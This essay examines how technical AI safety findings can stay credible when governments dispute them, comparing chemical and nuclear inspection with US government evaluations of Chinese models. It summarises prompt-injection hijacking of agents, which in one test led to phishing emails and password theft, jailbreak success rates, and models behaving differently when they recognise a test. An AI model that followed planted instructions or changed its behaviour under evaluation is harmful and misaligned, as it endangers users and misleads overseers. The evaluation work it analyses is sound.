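# Keeping technical AI safety findings credible when a powerful state disputes them

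## What it takes for a finding to survive a government's denial

A finding is a factual conclusion that an inspector or evaluator reports, such as that a soil sample contained traces of a nerve agent, that a plant holds undeclared uranium, or that an AI model can break into a computer network without human help. Governments decide separately how to respond. When an evaluator reports that an AI system is dangerous, or that a state has broken an agreement about AI, a powerful government may reply that the report is false or political. People elsewhere must then decide whom to believe, and few of them can repeat the test.

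AI evaluators have little experience of governments disputing their findings, though US government tests of Chinese models have begun to provide some. Inspectors of chemical weapons and nuclear material have decades of it. States are sometimes right to object, because inspectors make mistakes. A procedure that only made findings harder to attack would therefore protect the wrong ones too.

### Technical staff and voting states

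The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. It has 193 member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Under the Convention's *Article VIII*, the inspectors and other specialists in the Technical Secretariat may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. All member states sit in a Conference, and 41 of them sit on an Executive Council, which usually looks for consensus but can decide matters of substance by two-thirds of its whole membership. A proposal therefore needs 28 votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against it. In Syria the Secretariat has used two teams. The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) established whether chemicals had been used as weapons,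 but not who used them. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019 (OPCW, 2026), names those responsible.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounts of nuclear material, known as safeguards, to verify that states do not divert the material to weapons. Its statute has a similar rule against outside instructions to staff. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board then reports the state to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. This is automatic on paper, but in practice the Board has to vote, and Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that this step can be political in a way that the staff's assessments should not be. States have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance,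 and a vote that a state is in breach does not prove that it has a secret weapons programme. Diplomats unfortunately call the vote a "finding of non-compliance", although it is a decision that states make after reading the findings.

### AI evaluations and who runs them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two common kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or an automated system look for ways to make the model misbehave, adapting their attacks to the model. Both have weaknesses that an unfriendly government can use to dispute a finding. Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Red-team results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds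 of attack they run and which tools the model has, so two honest teams may disagree.

A failure to find danger is weak evidence of safety, as Bengio and colleagues stress. This probably makes an alarming finding easier to defend than a reassuring one. A well-documented run in which a model completes a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, whereas a hundred failed attempts do not rule out that a better team would have succeeded.

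Some of the testers work for governments, and the best known are at the UK's AI Security Institute and the American centre at the standards agency NIST, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Government institutes also test models together. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the three published joint exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and recorded what each of the ten member institutes did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute built tasks and translated test data, but no document shows it running a model. A joint report may therefore depend on fewer institutes than its list of participants suggests, and a critic would be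 right to ask how many of them could repeat the work.

Independent evaluators, which are mostly companies and non-profits, depend on the developers they assess. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that developers largely control what outsiders test, who pays and which results become public. They work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in this complaint, but others make it too. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers but can't see its inner workings. This is changing a little. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

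Developers also test their own models, though outsiders often cannot see the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run more tests in private. No treaty gives AI evaluators the right of entry that OPCW and IAEA inspectors have on paper.

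### From access to decision

A finding passes through several stages before any government votes on it, and an opponent can attack it at each one. A recent example comes from Syria. In October 2016 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder near a field hospital outside Kafr Zeita, injuring at least 35 people. The IIT attributed the attack to the Syrian air force in January 2026, more than nine years later.

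Much of the delay was due to a lack of access. According to SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights group, the Assad government refused the team entry and withheld information for most of the investigation, so the investigators had to work from a distance. The OPCW (2026) records that a member of the team first entered Syria in February 2025, after Assad had fallen. A government that refuses entry deprives investigators of evidence and can then complain that they never visited the site. With AI, the equivalent is to let evaluators query a model but keep them away from the company's internal systems, and then to object that they did not see the safeguards.

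The next step is sampling or, in AI, testing. Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* (2026) reports that the team at Kafr Zeita interviewed dozens of witnesses, analysed samples and reviewed satellite images. An opponent can say that someone planted, swapped or contaminated a sample. Investigators guard against this with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the sample and when. It may be even harder for AI evaluators to show exactly what they tested, because developers update models all the time. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluators examined, and that a new version needs a new assessment. So a government may well be right to object that the evaluators tested an old version, and readers may learn little from the finding about the model now in use.

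Analysts then decide what the results mean, and colleagues review their reasoning. A chemical may have an innocent source, and a high benchmark score may mean that a model has memorised the answers. An opponent can propose another explanation at this point, or publicise a disagreement within the team, as happened over the OPCW's investigation of the 2018 attack at Douma.

Opponents can also attack the report's wording. The IIT states a conclusion when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" it, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's. An opponent can present the phrase as an admission of doubt. Supporters also do damage when they drop the phrase and announce that the team has proved the case.

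The political decision comes last. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran called the resolution political, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Such a charge can be fair about a vote but irrelevant to the measurements the vote relied on. Alvira complains that governments blur the two, and so turn a quarrel with other states into a reason to distrust the inspectors.

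A finding depends on every technical stage being sound, so an opponent needs to find only one weak stage to attack it. Suppose, for illustration, that access, testing, analysis and reporting each have a 95% chance of being free of serious error, and that an error at one stage does not make errors at the others more likely. The chance that all four are sound is then 0.95^4, or about 81%. A team that is very good at every stage can therefore still produce a finding that a sensible outsider should have some doubts about.

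### Credible, true, accepted, enforced

A finding is credible to the degree that a competent person with no stake in the dispute has reason to believe it, which is different from whether it is true. An evaluator who keeps no logs may correctly report that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, but a neutral expert would still have little reason to believe the report. A laboratory might also follow every rule and report finding a nerve agent in a sample when the agent came from a contaminated instrument. Procedure directly affects a finding's credibility. Good procedure also makes the finding more likely to be true, but does not guarantee it.

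Acceptance, meaning that governments or the public act as if the finding is true, is a separate question. In the EEAS's *Syria* (2026), about a week after the IIT reported, the European Union condemned the Kafr Zeita attack and treated the team's conclusion as established. The EU risked little by accepting the finding, because Assad had gone and the new Syrian government was cooperating with the investigators. In 2017, any state that needed Assad's goodwill might have been less willing to accept the same evidence.

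Enforcement depends on power as well as on whether states accept a finding. The IAEA can inform the Security Council, as Wasil and colleagues note, but only the Council can impose sanctions. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. They restored those rights in July 2026 as a reward for cooperation, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Neither decision made the earlier findings more or less likely to be right. So a violator's going unpunished is poor evidence that the inspectors failed to make their case.

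A finding also has different audiences, which want different things from it. The disputing state will seldom concede, although its own scientists may read the annexes and a later government may take another view. Undecided states matter most where votes are close. An opponent can block a decision on the OPCW's Executive Council by making 14 of the 41 members hesitate, which is much easier than convincing them that the finding is false. Undecided states often have no laboratory to check the claim, so they rely on outside experts, who want the method and the data. The public mostly hears the accusation and the denial in the same news item, and may never learn what kind of evidence supported either.

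### How governments contest findings

An organised challenge, a state's sustained effort to discredit a finding, usually combines several methods. 38 North's *North Korea Responds to the UN Commission of Inquiry* (2014) recounts how the North Korean side reacted after a UN commission published a highly critical report on the country's human rights record in February 2014. By October, it had produced a rival report, changed its approach to a UN review of its record and mounted a diplomatic offensive at the General Assembly.

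The easiest method is plain denial. *The human rights violators' playbook* (Neistat, 2017) collects government replies to reports by Amnesty International, where Neistat was senior director for research. She was hardly neutral, but readers can judge the quotations for themselves, and some come from democracies. In response to a claim that Australia's treatment of refugees on Nauru amounted to torture, the country's prime minister called it "absolutely false" and did not elaborate. China has likewise dismissed US claims that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American AI models.

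Offering a rival explanation is harder for a government, because the explanation has to fit the evidence. Syria gave many such explanations of its chemical stockpile, and in 2016 the OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, called many of them "not scientifically or technically plausible" (Al-Bab, 2025). In May 2026, the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found in Syria. The discovery supports the inspectors' doubts about what Syria had declared, but it doesn't establish who dropped any particular cylinder.

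Governments also try to discredit the people who did the work. When Amnesty reported that Sudan had used chemical weapons in Darfur, Sudan's envoy to the UN said the report was "concocted mainly by a reckless adventurous staffer". A government can also avoid the evidence altogether by arguing that the investigators had no mandate to look, or by getting their mandate ended. Russia vetoed the renewal of the JIM, the joint UN and OPCW body that identified who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and its mandate lapsed in 2017.

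Leaks are harder to judge because a state can pass on selected internal documents to make an ordinary scientific disagreement look like a cover-up, but a leak may also be the only way outsiders learn of a real fault. A government can also deny outsiders access, as Iran has done since June 2025 at the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *World News September 10 2026* (2026).

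### How much a denial should count

Suppose a neutral reader is 80% confident in a finding, and then the accused government denies it. How far her confidence should fall depends on how often that government would deny a true finding compared with a false one. Say it would deny 95% of true findings and all false ones. Out of 100 findings like this one, 80 would be true and 20 false, and the government would deny 76 of the true ones and all 20 false ones. Of those 96 denied findings, 76, or 79%, are true, so her confidence should fall by less than one percentage point.

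In terms of odds, she starts at 4 to 1 in favour and multiplies by 0.95, the ratio of the two denial rates, which leaves 3.8 to 1. The ratio does all the work. If the government still denies every false finding but is more candid about true ones, its denials carry more information:

| Share of true findings that the government denies | Reader's confidence after a denial |
|---|---|
| 95% | 79% |
| 75% | 75% |
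| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 44% |

So a denial from a government with a record of admitting faults deserves more weight than one from a habitual denier. The 95% is an assumption, and readers will have to estimate the real figure from the government's past conduct, which is hard when earlier findings are also in dispute. The same reasoning applies to those who side with the accuser. If a rival government would endorse the finding whether or not it was true, its endorsement adds almost no evidence.

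Counting denials can also mislead. If ten governments denied a finding for independent reasons, each with the same 0.95 ratio, the reader's confidence should fall to about 71%. But allies who repeat one another's statements are not independent, so ten such denials should lower her confidence hardly more than the first did, although they may look like a consensus in news coverage.

A specific, checkable objection is different because the check gives the same result whoever asked for it, so the government's motives hardly matter. For example, the government might say that the digital fingerprint of the model file the evaluators tested does not match that of the released model. Anyone with both files can check this. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that an objection of this kind would survive checking for 5% of true findings and 50% of false ones. If this one survives, the reader's confidence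 in the finding should fall from 80% to about 29%. If it fails, her confidence should rise to about 88%.

This is why evaluators should answer such objections even when they come from a government with strong reasons to lie. Written objections help because inspectors can test them and reply point by point. IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024) describes one such document, a note of comments on two IAEA reports that Iran's mission in Vienna issued in June 2024. But a large foreign ministry can raise specific objections faster than a small team can check them, and some states will do this on purpose. It therefore makes sense for evaluators to begin with the objections that would overturn the conclusion if they were correct.

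## AI findings that governments have disputed

Critics outside government have raised checkable objections of this kind to US government tests of Chinese AI models. The Chinese government appears not to have commented on the tests, but it responded angrily when, in September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, became famous in January 2025 for performing well despite a low reported training cost. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss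 and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

The security results drew more attention. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. CAISI explains that hijacking an agent means planting malicious instructions in the material it reads, and evaluators count how often the agent follows them. CAISI's earlier experiments used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing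 emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the US models responded to 8%. CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted the inaccurate or misleading answers that matched Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many of these answers as the US models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

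In its announcement, NIST does not give the number of requests behind any of these results. This hardly matters for the jailbreak figure. Even if CAISI had used only 30 requests per model, the size of its 2026 set of malicious hacking requests, the 86-point gap between 94% and 8% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance could not explain it. With 30 requests, though, a gap between 20% and 10% could easily be due to chance. The hijacking ratio is harder to interpret without the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% versus 1% or 96% versus 8%, and a company choosing a model would treat those two cases very differently.

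Some of the numbers also changed in news coverage. CAISI found that one US model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more, but if one product costs 35% less than another, the other costs about 54% more. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* put DeepSeek's compliance with jailbroken requests at 95 to 100%. An average of 94% falls outside that range, so the two figures must describe different models or ways of scoring.

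### The Commerce Secretary's version

Introducing the results in the same announcement, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own text was more careful. MeriTalk noted that the staff called the results preliminary, warned that the measurements had known methodological limitations, and wrote that including models in the comparison did not "assert their superiority over any other model".

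Lutnick's claim about foreign AI also went further than the tests, in which the only foreign models were three from one Chinese company. Readers who learned of the results from his statement had some reason to suspect that the department wanted this answer. That suspicion doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, but a neutral reader should have less confidence in choices the staff made out of public view, such as which private benchmarks to build.

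Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He builds AI models without the usual content restrictions, so he has a stake in open models. His objections vary considerably in quality.

He stresses that CAISI found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. This is a fair reply to rumours that spread online, but NIST did not claim in its announcement to have found either. He also complains that CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison, but Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI explained how it paired the two models and acknowledged the limits of the pairing.

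His point about where a model runs is better. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, but the downloaded weights can be run without sending data anywhere. CAISI tested weights that it ran locally, according to TechRepublic, so its results describe the downloaded models and reveal little about the app's risks. NIST nonetheless warned of national security risks in its announcement and cited the growth in downloads, without separating the two uses.

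Hartford also asks why CAISI left out other open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral. He overlooks gpt-oss, an open-weight model that CAISI did include, but one model is a small sample. Companies that run closed models can add filters around them. If most of the US models had this protection, the gap between 94% and 8% partly reflects whether a model is open or closed. CAISI could have tested this by reporting gpt-oss separately in its headline results.

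His criticism applies most strongly to the political test, because CAISI checked the models for Chinese government narratives but not for American ones. Such a test can establish the useful but not very surprising fact that DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's claims more often than GPT-5 does, but not that they are more politically slanted overall.

### How the tests changed

CAISI's next evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. This time CAISI broke down the political results by language. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A single ratio, like September's "four times", would have hidden these differences. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions and warned readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones.

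CAISI also published a table of capability scores, which lets readers check its descriptions of the models. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on one hacking benchmark, but on the other Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 to DeepSeek V3.1's 36.7, a gain many people would not call modest. Kimi K2 Thinking also beat all three American models in the table on one mathematics test.

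The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 was a larger step. To combine many benchmarks into a single measure, CAISI (2026) borrowed item response theory from the design of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and rescaled them so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

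V4 scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months, behind models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Both could be honest, because the answer depends heavily on the choice of test:

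| Benchmark | Access to the tasks | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | restricted | 46% | 63% |

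This may be because V4 is weaker at long tasks that require tools. Training on public test questions may not fully explain it, because the hacking benchmark's tasks are public and V4 still trails by 14 points. The 32% is CAISI's estimate from a subset of the tasks. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking doesn't fit well on a scale that gives each model a single ability score, so a critic could weight the subjects differently and get a different number of months.

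Several changes made the evaluation harder to attack. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so nobody can fairly accuse it of picking the ones that V4 failed. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which is good evidence that it had set the model up properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and reporting favourable results like this makes its unfavourable ones more believable.

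CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) went further in July. It printed the claims that Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, had made about the model beside the government's results, with margins of error. Many of its conclusions are qualified with "probably". CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks across four malicious tasks, planting them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. However, the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building software exploits.

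CAISI ran downloaded GLM-5.2 weights on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards. The American models in the safeguard tests had their developers' extra filters switched on. The comparison is therefore a fair guide for someone deciding whether to download GLM-5.2, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's own service. The biology test scored answers on compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count as dangerous.

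Publishing more detail about a test gives critics more to challenge. In the hacking safeguards test, CAISI chose the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model and tried it on 30 requests. If evaluators choose the best jailbreak using the same requests they report results on, luck inflates the success rate. For example, if each jailbreak truly worked 10% of the time, independently of the others, the best of the 30 would appear to work about 22% of the time on average. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking tests by choosing attacks on one set of scenarios and scoring them on another, but its description of the jailbreak test mentions no such split. CAISI selected jailbreaks the same way for every model, so the selection probably distorts the absolute rates more than the ranking.

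The assessment also has smaller inconsistencies. Its cover is dated 8 July, but it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. It puts GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building, with a margin of 0.9 points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, gives the same model 24% on the same benchmark. The American and British institutes may have used different settings, but they don't explain the difference. Neither slip changes a conclusion, but a hostile ministry could still use both to attack the assessment in public.

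That joint assessment, which covered Moonshot AI's newest model, Kimi K3, was otherwise cautious. The institutes called their findings preliminary and widened the uncertainty on their overall hacking score because it rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes noted that the network had no active defenders, so success there is weaker evidence that the model could carry out a real attack.

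### GLM-5.3 and the missing reply

In August 2026 Z.ai itself announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic then ran its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for some caution about that comparison.

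Testers with less at stake also found the model capable. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds once in ten tries counts the same as one that always succeeds. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

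No public reply to any of these evaluations has come to light from Beijing, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. CAISI quotes the developers' performance claims, but those were part of product launches, not responses to the evaluations. The silence has a few plausible explanations. Z.ai had itself already said the most alarming thing about GLM-5.3, perhaps partly because a dangerous model is also an impressive one. The weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could expose a false denial. A ministry might also prefer not to publicise a report that few of its own citizens had read. The silence does not amount to agreement, and the CAISI evaluations cannot be counted as having survived an organised challenge, because no state has yet mounted one.

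### The distillation advisory

China did contest a different kind of finding, about distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House repeated the charge in an April memo, saying that the government had "information indicating" such campaigns. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

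On 8 September the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accusing Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as the government's most detailed public account so far. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies alleged the companies had exchanged millions of messages with American models since at least late 2024. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot AI had distilled 18 US models to train its Kimi series, and that the companies had hidden their traffic by spreading it over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers.

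These are specific allegations, but CyberScoop's account mentions no request logs, account names or payment records that an outsider could check. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said that the advisory contained no evidence at all. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) called the advisory unusually specific for a public intelligence document. Both descriptions can be fair, because naming a company and the models it allegedly copied makes an allegation easier to test without providing evidence for it.

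The accusation also combines several claims that need different evidence. Server logs could show that a group of accounts sent millions of questions to Claude, Anthropic's model. Linking those accounts to Moonshot AI would require payment or network records. Showing that Moonshot AI trained a model on the answers is even harder, because developers also question rival models to compare them with their own. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies wrote that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Outsiders can't check that judgement without the intelligence behind it.

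The agencies may have had good reasons to withhold their evidence, since publishing the logs could expose customers' data and help future distillers avoid detection. But the American companies hold the logs, the Chinese companies hold the training data, and both have strong commercial interests in the outcome. Outsiders have to take the claim largely on trust, whereas they can repeat CAISI's public tests by downloading GLM-5.2 if they have the hardware.

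### What China said in reply

China's replies on 9 September mixed three arguments, which call for different answers.

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. Stan points out that the foreign ministry did not address the allegations against particular companies, the account of how the traffic travelled, or the claim that teams had shared subscriptions bought in bulk. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. A denial this general and predictable should hardly change a neutral reader's mind.

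The commerce ministry also disputed that the conduct was wrong. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said that the US claims had no legal basis. The agencies' advisory had already described distillation as "a legitimate and useful technique", according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agencies objected to the companies allegedly gaining access by evading restrictions and breaking the American firms' terms of use. The ministry's defence, as Chen and Li report it, doesn't address this. But breaching a company's terms isn't necessarily a crime or an attack, and the agencies added a judgement to a factual claim when they called the conduct "malicious".

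The remaining argument was that Washington applies double standards. In July the commerce ministry had said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies also face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. A double standard would give other governments a good reason to resist American proposals for punishment, but it would have no bearing on whether Moonshot AI questioned 18 American models.

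The ministry both denies the accusation and defends the practice as normal, but it would not need the defence if the accusation were groundless. Lawyers often argue this way, and it isn't evidence of guilt, but it lets a government shift from "it did not happen" to "everyone does it" without conceding anything. Evaluators can make this shift visible by listing each factual claim and asking for a separate answer to each.

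American politicians made it harder to keep the dispute technical. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". China's commerce ministry was calling the advisory an attempt to suppress competition, and Bessent's remark made that easier to believe. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the advisory.

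### When the evidence concerns a government's own industry

Governments can be just as dismissive of risks from domestic companies. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three days later CAISI, part of his own administration, published its warning about GLM-5.3. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed robust regulation.

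Trump was dismissing a forecast about humanity's future, and evaluators cannot refute such a remark with a log file. His softer tone in November is poor evidence that a test persuaded him, because he mentioned no test in either remark. The harder case would be an American evaluation that found an American model dangerous just before its release, because CAISI's staff would be publishing against the interests of the department that employs them.

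### Which objections better procedure could have answered

CAISI could easily have addressed most of the fair criticisms of its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation. It could have put the number of requests beside each percentage in its announcement and reported gpt-oss separately from the closed models. For the political test, it could have added questions on topics about which the US government has spread misleading claims, put both sets of questions to every model, and had graders score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This test might well have confirmed that DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese government's line, but it might also have shown that American models repeat the US government's, and CAISI would have had to publish both results.

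No benchmark result could have resolved the complaint about Lutnick. The remedy is to publish technical results on their own and let ministers comment elsewhere. CAISI's notices on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 quote no politicians, which removes an easy ground for criticism.

Procedure could have helped address the factual dispute over the distillation advisory. The agencies could have let a few outside specialists inspect the logs in confidence and publish their conclusions about each company. They could also have given each company the details of the accounts attributed to it, so that a refusal to answer would at least have been informative. The same specialists could examine the commerce ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models, if the ministry supplied its evidence. Even if governments accepted every log as genuine, they could still disagree about the political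 question of whether distillation against a company's terms deserves sanctions.

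## Chain of custody: proving what was tested

Outside specialists could learn little from the distillation logs unless they knew that nobody had edited them. Weapons inspectors face the same problem with soil samples. A laboratory can establish that a sample contains a nerve agent, but a government can accept that result and still claim that someone planted it. Inspectors answer with a documented chain of custody, backed by seals that would reveal tampering.

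### How the OPCW handles a sample

When OPCW inspectors can reach a site, they choose the sampling points and take the samples themselves. They collect only about 250 grams of soil, 250 millilitres of water, or 2.5 millilitres of a liquid that may be a chemical weapon, which they dilute on the spot. According to *Sampling and Analysis*, an overview the OPCW's laboratory produced in about 2014, the inspectors then divide the sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two for analysis on site and set five aside. If the Director-General agrees to send the sample abroad, at least two outside laboratories analyse it.

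In early 2003 the OPCW rehearsed its off-site sample handling with a sample prepared by a laboratory in Singapore. The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) records the steps, some to the quarter-hour. The team leader split, sealed and packed the sample on 25 January. A cargo plane took it to Luxembourg, because no carrier was available to the Netherlands, and a staff member escorted it by road to the OPCW's laboratory at Rijswijk. It arrived at 00:30 on 30 January and was kept overnight in an archive that nobody could enter alone. In the morning staff checked the seals and weights of the five vials while a confidentiality officer watched. They kept two vials and sent one each to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States, along with look-alike vials of known content to test the laboratories.

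Each step answers a particular objection and leaves another one standing:

| Step | Objection it answers | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors take the sample themselves | A party to the conflict supplied it | Someone contaminated the ground beforehand |
| Seals, forms and photographs | Someone opened the container on the way | A swap before sealing |
| Weighing the vials | Someone added or removed liquid | A replacement of the same weight |
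| A portion for the inspected state | The OPCW doctored its own portions | Contamination before the split |
| An escort during transport | A courier or customs officer interfered | A dishonest escort |
| Two or more outside laboratories | One laboratory made a mistake | Both received the same bad sample |
| Retained portions | Nobody can check the result later | Decay in storage |

Giving the inspected state its own portion of the sample is probably the cleverest part of this procedure, because it helps to expose wrong findings as well as defend right ones. A government that suspects a swap can analyse its portion, and if it finds nothing, it has a serious argument that outsiders can examine. If it complains about the sample but never publishes a result, outsiders can take that into account.

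The Chemical Weapons Convention helps protect samples in transit by extending privileges and immunities to those that inspectors carry through other member states. Degradation in storage is harder to guard against. The OPCW's scientific advisers have studied how quickly stored samples become too degraded to give credible results, so a retained portion is useful in a later dispute only for a limited time.

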